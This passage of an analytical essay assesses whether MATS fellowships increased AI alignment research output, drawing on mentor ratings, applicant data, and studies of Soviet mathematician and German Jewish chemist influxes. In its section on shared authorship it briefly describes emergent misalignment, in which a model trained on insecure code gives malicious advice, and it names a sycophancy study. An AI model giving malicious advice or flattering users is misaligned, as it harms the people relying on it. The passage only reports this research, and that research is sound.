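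The event that comes closest to an outside shock is the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major funders of AI safety. It failed in November 2022 for reasons unrelated to alignment. Kidd recalled that in the summer before, everyone seemed to be getting their projects funded, and that MATS was one of the few projects from that period to survive. MATS had never taken FTX money, and Good Ventures dates its grant for the third cohort to the month of the collapse. The collapse therefore did not stop MATS from growing to 58 fellows. It may have contributed to the flat year that followed, since the remaining funders received requests from more projects.

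One could compare research agendas that had relied on FTX with those that had not, to see whether the first group fell behind. This comparison would not isolate the effect of labor, because the lost grants had paid for equipment and established researchers' salaries as well as for newcomers. Kidd also said that very few of the people who came to the San Francisco Bay Area that summer got jobs, so many of them might not have become alignment researchers even if FTX had survived.

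The new autumn cohort is a clearer jump in size. Before the expansion, Kidd wrote that MATS wanted to add an autumn programme and raise its summer and winter cohorts to 120 fellows, at $40,800 per additional fellow. This could nearly double the number of fellows per year, over a period too short for the field to change as much. However, the first autumn fellows finished on December 4, 2026, and most of their papers will not appear until 2027 or later. Some will not be about alignment, since the biosecurity and founding tracks began that autumn.

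The growth of MATS was not a supply shock in the strict sense during the years that can be studied now. Comparing subfields helps control for causes that affected all of them about equally, such as a general rise in funding. It helps less with the arrival of better models, which gave experimenters many more things to test but helped theorists much less. Output could therefore have risen fastest in the checkable subfields even if every subfield had received the same number of newcomers.

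## Checking that the new researchers were additional and as able as earlier ones

Low output per newcomer could mean that checkable problems ran out, that the newcomers were less able than earlier researchers, or that they would have entered alignment anyway. Suppose 100 fellows join a subfield with plenty of checkable problems, where an able researcher produces half a validated result a year. If 50 would have come anyway, the fellowship adds 25 results a year. If all 100 are additional but half as productive, it also adds 25. If only 50 are additional and they are half as productive, it adds 12.5, and someone who expected 50 could wrongly conclude that the subfield was short of problems.

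### Mentors' ratings

The most detailed evidence on ability comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned website generated on May 10 to help plan selection for the autumn cohort. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. The averages of those four scores, out of 10, are in MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*

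| Cohort | Evaluations | Mean | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Share at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38 | 8.12 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50 | 8.00 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56 | 7.75 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75 | 8.25 | 40% |

Some of the site's written summaries don't match its tables, which are more reliable. The summary of these ratings gives the share at 8 or above as around 25–35%, but the tables show a range of 22% to 40%. Another summary describes the share of applicants with doctorates as falling, but the MATS table shows it rising from 20% to 28% between cohorts 6.0 and 9.0. The tables also have errors. For cohort 6.0, they show 22% of evaluations at 8 or higher but a quarter at 8.12 or higher, which can't both be right.

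Taken at face value, the mean ratings were flat through cohort 8.0 and then rose. The quartiles imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which makes the standard error of the difference between cohorts 6.0 and 9.0 about 0.17. The rise of 0.32 is a little under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. A large fall in average ratings is unlikely.

However, different mentors may not use the same scale. MATS changes its mentors from cohort to cohort, and only seven of the 23 in winter 2023-24 had mentored in an earlier one. Steady ratings could therefore hide an improvement if newer mentors are stricter, or a decline if they are more generous. The scores also depend on the formula. Cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 originally had a different composite score, with means between 6.98 and 7.10. For cohort 7.0, that is at least 0.24 points below the figure in the table, a difference equal to most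 of the gap between the lowest and highest cohorts.

Comparing ratings only from mentors who supervised several cohorts would remove much of this problem. Common standards would help in future. MATS recommended standardised mentor evaluations after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025.

The ratings start in summer 2024, so they also don't cover the years when MATS grew fastest. MATS published an average of 8.1 for winter 2023-24, but those mentors were answering a different question: how strongly they believed a fellow should receive support to continue. The drop from 8.1 to 7.20 is therefore not evidence of decline.

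### What applications predict

MATS became much more selective as applications grew, but being more selective improves a cohort only if the selection process identifies people who will do well. MATS selected applicants partly by using a general programming test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares scores on this test with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings.

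The test predicted admission fairly well. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 for cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. A useless test would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1. But fellows who did better on the test did not tend to get better ratings. Among the 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort with both a test score and a rating, the correlations between scores and ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

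The site recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, because the second comparison included only people MATS had already admitted. In winter 2023-24, 40% of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants, so scores varied less among fellows, which weakens any correlation with other measures. Fellows who got in with low scores had presumably impressed a mentor in some other way. The test might still separate good applicants from bad ones across the whole pool. Even so, a rise in fellows' average score is weak evidence that later fellows were better researchers.

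Applications as a whole predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. The accompanying text gives a figure below 25% for every cohort, which is wrong for two of the three. The percentages are probably too high, because with so few fellows even random numbers would appear to explain some of the variation. If the model for cohort 7.0 had five predictors and the later ones nine, as the site's notes suggest, random numbers would on average explain 9%, 14% and 17%. The data for cohort 7.0 therefore predicted ratings no better than chance. The later models included reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence, which may have helped.

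Mentors also use interviews and trial tasks, which the models leave out, so selection may work better than the models' results imply. But if it is roughly as noisy as those results imply, the last person admitted to a cohort of 120 need not be much weaker than the last admitted to one of 60. MATS wrote in its winter 2023-24 review that the applicants it had narrowly rejected were generally quite talented.

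### The dispute over fellows' quality

Some people who know the programme well think fellows have become worse. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, argued with Ryan Kidd about this in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd had written in the post that programmes could protect quality by enforcing high standards, and that growth would probably do more good in total even if it lowered the average. Habryka replied that a programme with money and prestige attracts people who learn to pass its filters. He thought it was very obvious that the median fellow's quality had fallen continuously over the last few cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a programme, half the fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future).

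Kidd said that measures of technical ability, including mentor ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores, had consistently increased, although he had no plots ready. From his own experience, he thought Habryka's claim about half the fellows was wrong. He suggested that Habryka was seeing a shift from theoretical towards empirical mentors and research agendas.

The ratings that MATS published the following May show neither the consistent increase nor the continuous fall. The three cohorts that had finished most recently when they argued had mean ratings of 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16. Kidd may have been thinking of earlier cohorts, for which no comparable ratings are public.

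Habryka and Kidd were judging different abilities. Habryka said he did not care much about additional machine-learning skill. He guessed that ratings were rising because more mentors wanted little besides that skill, and Kidd largely agreed but considered this a good thing. Kidd also expected that the average fellow now spent much more time on experiments, and less on reading about AI safety strategy, than three years earlier. A cohort could therefore improve on Kidd's measure while getting worse at what Habryka cared about.

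The separate scores for safety knowledge and mission alignment may not show whether this happened, because mentors who rate a fellow highly on one quality tend to rate that fellow highly on all of them. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses the weighted average of the four scores that captures the most variation between fellows. That average captured 60% to 69% of the variation, depending on the cohort, with nearly equal weight on each score. If the scores were unrelated, it would capture about 25%. A mentor impressed by someone's experiments may give that person a good mark for safety knowledge without having discussed it much.

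The negative correlation between fellows' coding scores and mission-alignment ratings gives Habryka some support. It was −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, so stronger coders tended to be rated as less committed to the mission. But MATS may have admitted weaker coders partly because they were unusually motivated, which would produce the same pattern among fellows even if good programmers in general were no less committed.

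A fellow who attended in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The earlier cohort had more people who impressed this fellow, but also more who were very incompetent. The ratings also became less spread out, though over a shorter period. Between cohorts 6.0 and 8.0, the upper quartile fell from 8.12 to 7.75 and the lower quartile rose from 6.38 to 6.56. The changes are small, and the upper quartile recovered to 8.25 in cohort 9.0. But changes at the top could matter more than changes in the median, since MATS expects most of its impact to come from the most promising fellows.

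The application for cohort 10.0 included a measure closer to Habryka's concern. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, applicants ranked AI risks and were scored from 0 to 100 on how well their ranking matched a reference list. An applicant could match the list without being able to explain it, though. The fellow who attended both cohorts proposed that applicants, without internet access, answer basic questions about alignment, such as why training might lead a system to seek power. Asking every future cohort the same questions would show whether understanding was rising or falling.

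The dispute affects the choice between the labor and checkability explanations because different subfields may need different abilities. Technical skill probably helps most with problems that have a clear test. Without such a test, researchers rely more on their understanding of the problem to tell whether they are making progress. If fellows' technical skill held steady while their understanding declined, results would rise in checkable subfields and stay flat in the others, even if both had plenty of good problems. The checkability explanation predicts the same pattern, so comparing subfields would not reveal the real cause.

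### Whether fellows would have entered anyway

MATS asked its winter 2023-24 fellows what they would most likely have done that winter if the programme had not existed. In response, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, 21% said work at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said classes. So up to 37% thought they would have done alignment research anyway. The share who would eventually have entered the field may be higher, because someone with a technology job that winter could have moved into alignment a year later.

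In an earlier survey, 35% of responding alumni said they would have done MATS without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, cites a similar figure, 30%, and argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment. That is plausible, though some of them could afford to come unpaid only because MATS covered housing and meals. In an opt-in survey by MATS in 2025, 123 alumni described what they thought the programme had done for them, but they could not observe what would have happened without it.

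Kidd says MATS emphasises "acceleration over conversion", meaning that it focuses more on bringing people into research sooner than on recruiting people who would never have come. Acceleration adds labour, but counting fellows overstates how much. If a programme brings 200 people into the field every year, each six months early, the field is about 100 people larger at any given time, before subtracting those who leave.

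Even a fellow who would not otherwise have entered the field may not enlarge it. Thomas-Walters points out that an alumnus who gets a job adds a researcher only if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good.

### Comparing fellows with waitlisted applicants

A better test would follow similar people who did and did not get a place. Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published such a comparison. MATS has suitable groups among its 2,203 applicants for cohort 10.0. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 189 of them were good enough for at least one stream to rank them. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waitlist.

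Whether each person has published is easy to look up, and the rate in several earlier cohorts was near 60%. If both groups have about that rate, the standard error of the difference between them is:

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/126 + 1/63)) = 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points

The study would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, only if the true difference were at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 21 points (for example, if 81% of fellows published and 60% of waitlisted people did). If the true gap were 10 points, still a substantial benefit, the study would miss it about three times in four. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 560 people with offers and 280 on waitlists, or between four and five cohorts the size of 10.0.

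Thomas-Walters prefers to measure whether people work full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. This would measure added labor more directly, but it would do little to solve the problem of the small sample. If 80% of both groups stayed in the field, the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 17 percentage points. The result for cohort 10.0 would also not be available until late 2027.

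Some waitlisted people join a fellowship anyway, which makes a real effect harder to see. They may receive an offer when someone else declines, or they can apply again. MATS took applications for its autumn cohort until June 7. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 26% of applicants for cohort 10.0 had applied before, and that streams ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. Waitlisted people can also join another programme. Weronika Żurek, whom Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

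If a third of the waitlisted group ends up in MATS or something equally useful, a true effect of 21 points would appear as a gap of about 14, and the study would detect it less than half the time. The true effect would have to be about 32 points to be detected reliably. Counting the people who got in later as fellows would not fix this, because they are probably the strongest or most persistent people on the waitlist, and removing them would make the rest look worse. Comparing everyone by the original decision is safer, although the gap will understate the benefit of a fellowship.

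The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because mentors preferred the people who received offers, and some of those people would have done better even without MATS. Thomas-Walters suggests reducing this bias by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, who should differ little in ability. Each MATS stream has its own ranking, so the natural comparison is between the last person to get an offer and the first on the waitlist in the same stream. That would leave far fewer than 189 people and measure the benefit only for borderline applicants, though they are the relevant group for judging what larger cohorts add.

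A lottery among the ranked applicants would remove the bias but would not enlarge the sample. Kidd opposes a lottery because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. He also thinks weaker selection would be harmful when advanced AI may be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters replied that a retrospective comparison would not change how applicants are selected.

Such a comparison could start with MATS cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, which had about 350 fellows. MATS has the application records for those cohorts and already tracks alumni publications. With 175 applicants who narrowly missed a place in those years, and a publication rate of 60%, researchers could reliably detect a gap of about 13 percentage points between the groups. They would need to find out what the rejected applicants did next, and to have consent or another legal basis for using their records.

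## What earlier influxes of scientists teach about the method

Even an exact count of the researchers fellowships added would not show how much output should have risen. Economists have studied two earlier influxes of scientists that had clearer outside causes. Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany. Answers are fairly easy to check in both fields, yet American output rose strongly after the chemists arrived and did not clearly rise after the mathematicians arrived.

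### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For decades the Soviet government restricted contact with Western scientists, and mathematicians on the two sides specialised in different fields. Between 1984 and 1989, differential equations made up 18% of Soviet papers and about 5% of American ones. Almost nobody expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet competitors in mind.

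Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), identified 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, of whom 336 settled in the United States. They joined 29,392 American mathematicians, an increase of only 1.1%. But from 1992 to 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans. Their share of papers published in the United States rose to about 12% in the ten most Soviet-style fields and stayed below 4% in the ten most American ones.

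This unevenness made a comparison possible. Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier work matched Soviet specialities. One of their three measures was an index of similarity:

similarity = 1 − ½ × (sum over all fields of |American's share of papers − Soviet share of papers|)

Suppose there are only two fields. An American wrote 80% of her papers in the first and 20% in the second, while Soviet mathematicians wrote 30% of theirs in the first and 70% in the second. The shares differ by 0.5 in each field, so her similarity is 0.5. It would be 1 if the shares were identical and 0 if she had worked only in fields where no Soviet mathematician worked. A simpler measure was the correlation between the two sets of shares.

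Borjas and Doran then compared each American's output before and after 1992, using a model that amounts to:

papers in a year = personal average + year effect + experience effect + θ × overlap (from 1992 onwards)

The personal average accounts for lasting differences in ability, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all mathematicians equally. θ is the extra change among Americans whose work overlapped more with Soviet work. With correlation as the measure of overlap, θ was −0.13 papers a year. Over 17 years this comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American published. But that is the difference between someone whose work matched Soviet work perfectly and someone whose work was uncorrelated with it. The average correlation among American thesis advisers was 0.09, which implies a loss of 0.2 papers over the same period.

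After 1992, the most exposed quarter of Americans also wrote about 18% fewer papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth for their year, and about 15% fewer in the most-cited twentieth. (The article's text gives a fall of 20.4% for the top twentieth, but its table gives that estimate for the top tenth.) Americans who wrote papers with an émigré avoided the fall but did not write more top papers than before.

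### Whether total output grew

A loss for some Americans would not matter much to the field if the émigrés more than made up for it. To find out whether they did, Borjas and Doran used publication records from before 1992 to predict what Americans would have published each year from 1992 to 1999 without the influx.

| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter of Americans | 5,062 | 4,015 |
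| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The total was slightly below the prediction. A second calculation, for 1992 to 2008, put it slightly above, at 7,831 papers a year compared with a predicted 7,548. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés' papers roughly replaced those that Americans no longer wrote.

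These totals are less certain than the loss among exposed Americans. The first prediction was 28% too low for the least exposed quarter, which the influx should hardly have affected, so it may be well off for the other groups too. The influx was also small, adding 3.4% to the American supply of mathematicians as measured by the émigrés' earlier papers. Dividing the change in output by this increase gives an elasticity of about −0.8 for the 1990s and 1.1 for the longer period. Given the published standard errors, the first could be anywhere from −2.0 to 0.4 and the second from −0.2 to 2.3, so only the 1990s figures rule out an elasticity of 1.

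### A limit other than checkable problems

Mathematical results are about as easy to check as any in research, and the field still had problems to solve. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a Soviet visitor was helping him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

Faculty jobs were scarcer. Between the 1990-91 and 1994-95 academic years, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American doctorate-granting mathematics departments rose from 6,008 to 6,147, and the leading 82 departments shrank. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all of them refused. In *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, Borjas and Doran (2014) call the demand for research in this period "completely inelastic", meaning that it did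 not grow when more and better mathematicians became available. Journal space and readers' attention were also limited.

Evidence from other countries supports this account. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, the output of those whose work overlapped with Soviet work tended to fall more where more accomplished émigrés arrived, and where mathematicians published more in international journals. Competition for local jobs would explain the first pattern, and competition for journal space would explain the second. But ten countries is a small sample, and the two factors explained much less of the variation across a wider set of 26.

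The earlier model of a subfield therefore needs a third limit. If J is the number of results that the available posts and journals can support in a year, then:

validated results = the smallest of r × L, V and J

If the subfield with 200 checkable problems, where each researcher could produce half a result a year, had paid posts for only 110 people, then doubling the number of people who want to work there from 100 to 200 would raise output only from 50 results a year to 55. The elasticity would be 0.14, even though most of the checkable problems would remain untouched. A weak response to labor in alignment would therefore not, alone, show that checkable problems are scarce.

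Comparing junior and senior researchers is one way to tell these limits apart. When posts are scarce, people without secure ones should suffer most. Among American mathematicians with less than ten years' experience, those whose work was perfectly correlated with Soviet work became about three times as likely to stop publishing in a given year as those whose work was uncorrelated. Among those with at least 20 years' experience, the two groups differed little. If the field had run short of problems instead, tenured mathematicians should have struggled too, since a permanent post does not supply new problems. One could make the same comparison in alignment, between researchers on short grants and those with lasting jobs.

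### Americans who changed fields

In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) studied where the affected Americans went by tracking the subject of every paper. They counted each mathematician's career as starting with their first paper.

Before the influx, Americans who had started in a Soviet-style field wrote 30% to 35% of their later papers outside such fields. By 2005 the share was about 50%. Americans who had started elsewhere moved into Soviet-style fields no more often than before. After adjusting for experience and for lasting differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran estimated that the influx raised movement out of Soviet-style fields by 12 percentage points relative to movement into them.

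New mathematicians avoided these fields too. The share of Americans' first papers that were in Soviet-style fields fell from 33% in 1989 to about 22% in 2007. Part of this fall was probably a worldwide trend, but the share fell 5.5 percentage points more in the United States than in other countries, which had received a smaller influx.

Changing fields is hard, so people are unlikely to do it for a small advantage. Before the influx, mathematicians from Soviet-style fields who published outside those fields for the first time did so an average of 2.3 years after their previous paper. After the influx, the average was 5.1 years. Some may have moved because they were already struggling to publish, so the time needed to learn a new subject may not explain all of the delay. The most prolific mathematicians tended to stay, perhaps because they gained most from the newcomers' ideas.

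If many researchers left a crowded alignment subfield, that would therefore be weak evidence that its problems had run out, because they could just as easily be leaving to escape competition for posts. It would be more informative if they stayed even as competition got worse. Mathematicians who left differential equations could find checkable problems in dozens of other fields, whereas alignment researchers might stay because they see few such problems elsewhere. They might also stay because funders pay only for work in that subfield.

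### German Jewish chemists and American patents

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) studied 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities. Ninety-three lost their posts, and 26 of them later worked in the United States.

The researchers treated each American patent class as a field. They compared 60 classes in which at least one émigré held a patent with 106 in which only other German or Austrian academic chemists did. They left out the émigrés' own patents, so the figures measure patenting by American inventors.

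| | Patents per class per year, before the dismissals | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149 | 287 |
| Comparison classes | 218 | 249 |

Patenting rose by 138 in the first group and by 30 in the second, a difference of 108. The difference fell to 75, or 31% of the comparison classes' average over the whole period, after adjusting for the age of each class, foreign patenting, and agreements between firms to pool patents.

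Émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, Moser and colleagues made a second estimate based on the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been choosing fields to suit an American career. This method, called instrumental variables, uses only the part of the émigrés' field choices that an earlier, unrelated fact can predict. It gave an increase of 71%. The estimates became smaller or less precise when the researchers accounted for each class's earlier trend, so the true effect may be below these figures.

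The growth came almost entirely from newcomers. American inventors who already held patents in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive, and by one estimate they became slightly less likely to patent. But each patent class in the émigrés' fields gained about 58 new inventors a year, and three quarters of these inventors had never patented in any of the 166 classes. A study that followed only incumbents, as the main comparison in mathematics did, would have missed the increase. A study of alignment therefore needs to count the work of incumbents, fellows and later recruits together.

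The increase also took time, and was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, long after the first émigrés arrived. Inventors who ever shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents in total before 1933 and 568 after. If alignment fellows have most of their effect through the people they later work with, the few years of data available now will understate that effect.

Moser and colleagues suggest that Soviet and American mathematicians may have competed for journal space and other resources that were fixed in the short run. Inventors do not compete for a fixed number of patents, and chemical companies could hire more inventors. This difference probably explains some of the contrast, but the two studies also measured different outputs in different periods. Together they show that adding researchers to a field with checkable problems does not guarantee a large increase in output.

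### Crowding for attention

Growth may harm a field even when jobs and funding keep up. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a subject produced more papers, citations went to papers that were already famous, and the subject's central works did not change faster. One of their measures was the rank correlation of a subject's 50 most-cited papers between years, which is high when the same papers stay at the top in the same order.

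When there are too many papers to read, scholars may rely on work that everyone already knows. A new paper that does not build on a famous one may then struggle to gain attention. In alignment, this could make new work cluster around established agendas even if there were plenty of checkable problems elsewhere.

The effect is uncertain for a field of several hundred people, where a diligent researcher can still follow much of the literature. The pattern may also arise because small, new fields try many approaches until they settle on a productive one, which then helps them grow. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that their analyses cannot rule this out. Alignment is young enough that some settling on particular approaches would be normal even if fellowships had not enlarged it.

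### Applying the design to alignment

A similar study of alignment would begin with the work that incumbents had done before the influx, for example up to 2021. Each incumbent's exposure would be:

exposure = sum over subfields of (share of the incumbent's earlier papers in the subfield × new fellows there / researchers already there)

Suppose two subfields each had 50 researchers, and one gained 100 fellows while the other gained 5. An incumbent with 80% of her earlier papers in the first and 20% in the second has an exposure of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.62. Exposure has to be based on earlier papers because current ones may reflect a decision to avoid or join the newcomers. One would then compare the change in output between heavily and lightly exposed incumbents.

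That comparison would show how the influx affected incumbents. Deciding between the labor and checkability explanations also requires each subfield's total output and a judgement of how checkable its problems are. The invented figures below assume that the two subfields with many fellows grew by the same proportion.

| Subfield | Validated results before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable, many fellows | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
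| Checkable, few fellows | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Hard to check, many fellows | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Hard to check, few fellows | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

In the checkable subfields, output grew 67% more where there were many fellows (2.0 / 1.2 = 1.67), while in the others the number of fellows made no difference. The checkability explanation predicts both results.

Comparing checkable subfields only with each other also helps to separate the effect of fellows from that of better AI models. Growth that the models caused in all of these subfields is included in the ratio of 1.2 and cancels out of the result. The effect of new paid positions does not cancel out in the same way, so the study would also have to record how many each subfield gained.

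### Where the design fails to transfer

The most serious difficulty is the small number of researchers. With 29,392 mathematicians, the standard error of the estimated loss was 0.036 papers a year. Standard errors vary inversely with the square root of the sample size, so with 300 people, roughly the number who worked in technical AI safety in 2022, it would be about 0.36, all else equal. That is nearly three times the loss that Borjas and Doran found. The alignment influx was much larger relative to its field, so its effects may be larger too. But the mathematicians' records covered 14 years before the influx and 17 after it, while alignment has only a few years of each, and a subfield that barely existed in 2021 has no earlier output to compare.

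Having more people in each subfield would not fully solve this, because an event such as a new model or a large grant can affect everyone in a subfield at once. The number of subfields therefore matters more than the number of researchers. Suppose there are six subfields, three with many fellows and three with few. If fellows had no effect and growth were random, the three with many fellows would still be the three fastest-growing one time in 20.

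Alignment also lacks a settled list of subfields. Staff at the American Mathematical Society have assigned every mathematics paper to a field since long before anyone wanted to study the Soviet influx. An alignment paper that tests whether a model hides its aims could count as work on deception, evaluations or interpretability. Someone who already knows which projects succeeded might, even unintentionally, draw the boundaries to favour one explanation. It would be safer to have several people sort the papers without seeing the outcomes, then repeat the analysis with different boundaries. A result that reversed when a few papers changed category would deserve little weight. Borjas and Doran tried four definitions of a Soviet-style field, and one of their main estimates of switching ranged from 10 to 14 percentage points across them.

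Finally, in alignment, established researchers train the newcomers. The Soviet émigrés had published about 18 papers each on average between 1978 and 1991, and had chosen their specialities without American help. Fellows go where mentors are already active and well funded, so output in those subfields might have grown quickly even without the fellows. The chemists' study solved a similar problem by using choices that people had made before the shock. A study of alignment could look at subfields that got fewer fellows than planned because a mentor withdrew at short notice for personal reasons, but there may be too few such cases to analyse.

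Mentoring also changes the incumbents' own output, because it takes time from their research but gives them co-authors. Borjas and Doran credited every author with a whole paper, which would be misleading here. Suppose a mentor who used to write two papers a year now writes one alone and three with fellows, one fellow on each. Adding up everyone's credits gives seven papers, although only four exist. Counting each paper once for its subfield avoids the double counting but doesn't measure how much the fellow contributed to a joint paper.

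Established researchers who change subfields can also distort the comparison. If fellows take over routine experiments in a checkable subfield, some senior researchers may move to a harder one that received few fellows. Output there would rise because of the influx, but the comparison would count that rise as growth that would have happened anyway, and so understate the fellowships' effect.

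## Counting publications and judging what they achieved

By May 2026, MATS had 527 alumni and reported more than 200 publications with over 12,300 citations, or roughly 0.4 papers per alumnus and 60 citations per paper. These averages are hard to interpret because fellows write most papers with mentors and other researchers, and the newest fellows have had little time to publish.

### Shared authorship

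For each item on its publications page, MATS lists all the authors and then names those who were fellows. Across the 18 items dated between mid-September and mid-November 2026, fellows hold 28 of the 84 author credits, or a third. One item, an essay on distributing wealth after AI takes over most work, lists no fellows. Among the four older papers featured on the page, from 2023 and early 2025, fellows hold 6 of 39 credits. One of the four, a study of sycophancy, had 19 authors, of whom only Meg Tong was a fellow. Another introduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained only to write insecure code also starts giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. One of its eight authors was a fellow.

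Dividing each of the four papers equally among its authors would give fellows credit for 0.8 of a paper in total. That is probably too little, since the first author of a machine-learning paper usually does most of the work, and fellows are often first authors. Crediting fellows with all four papers is too much, because many co-authors were established researchers who would have published something that year anyway.

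MATS uses the label "fellow" inconsistently. It lists Alex Cloud as a fellow on a paper about hidden propensities in language models, but not on one about removing unintended behaviour. The number of papers also depends on how researchers divide their work. Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham published two papers within two weeks in October 2026, both on what an inspector could learn about secret computing from a facility's power use. Both concern governance, so neither counts as alignment research as defined here.

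### Publication rates by cohort

The share of fellows with at least one paper is a better way to compare cohorts, because a fellow who writes five papers counts only once. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* has data on 382 fellows from cohorts 5 to 9. In the table, fellows who attended more than one cohort are listed under their latest one.

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension | Published, whole cohort | Mean citations per fellow |
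|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) | 44 |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) | 35 |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) | 16 |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) | 7 |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – | 12 of 87 (14%) | 2 |

In cohort 6, 94% of the fellows who stayed for the extension published, compared with 62% of the others. This difference does not measure the effect of the extension alone, because fellows whose projects are going well are more likely to apply, and MATS awards extensions partly on the quality of the project. MATS turns some applicants down; its *Winter 2024* gives an acceptance rate of 72% for extensions in a different cohort.

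Suppose a cohort has 80 fellows, half with strong projects and a 90% chance of publishing, and half with weaker projects and a 50% chance. The expected publication rate for the whole cohort is 70%. If only the 40 fellows with strong projects get extensions, the expected rate will be 90% for extended fellows and 50% for the rest, even if the extension does nothing. If MATS also gives extensions to 20 of the others, the expected rate among extended fellows falls to 77%, although nobody's chance of publishing has changed.

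MATS extended the fellowships of 44% of the cohort 6 fellows in the data, 63% of those in cohort 7 and 78% of those in cohort 8. Between cohorts 6 and 7, the publication rate fell from 94% to 80% among fellows with extensions and rose from 62% to 70% among the rest, while the overall rate hardly changed.

After cohort 7 the combined rate fell to 59% and then to 14%. MATS attributes most of the fall to time, since cohort 6 had about two years to publish and cohort 9 only about six months. Time alone could produce roughly these figures if, for example, 15% of every cohort published within six months, 60% within a year and 75% within eighteen months. But if AI tools have made papers faster to write, the figures would also fit a real decline among recent fellows.

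Cohort 5 is an exception, because it is the oldest but has a lower publication rate than cohorts 6 and 7. The gap between cohorts 5 and 6 is 11 percentage points with a standard error of about 8, so it could be due to chance. The data also cover only 51 of cohort 5's 63 fellows. The rate for the whole cohort would be 71% if all 12 missing fellows had published, and 52% if none had.

Comparing cohorts at equal age would require the date of each fellow's first paper. One could then calculate the share of each cohort that had published within 12 months of starting, and within 24 months, leaving out any cohort still too young. It would be best to count only papers that grew out of the fellowship, because otherwise older cohorts would get credit for work their members did later in other jobs.

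Even among cohorts of equal age, the publication rate partly reflects whom MATS admits. In cohorts 8 and 9, the best single predictor of whether a fellow would publish was the reviewers' score for the publication record in their application. People who had published before tended to publish again, and some would have done so without MATS.

Citations depend even more on age. Multiplying the averages in the table by the number of fellows gives about 6,800 citations, which counts a paper's citations once for each fellow who worked on it. If these data and MATS's total of 12,300 cover the same kinds of papers, the remaining citations, at least 44% of the total, went to papers by people from the trial and the first three full cohorts. Those cohorts had only about 150 fellows, but their papers have had longer to collect citations and came out when there was less other work to cite.

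### How much each measure of success reveals

None of these figures counts validated results. Publication is the weakest evidence that a result has been validated, because anyone can post a paper online. A citation is slightly better because it shows that another author noticed the work, but authors also cite papers to criticise them.

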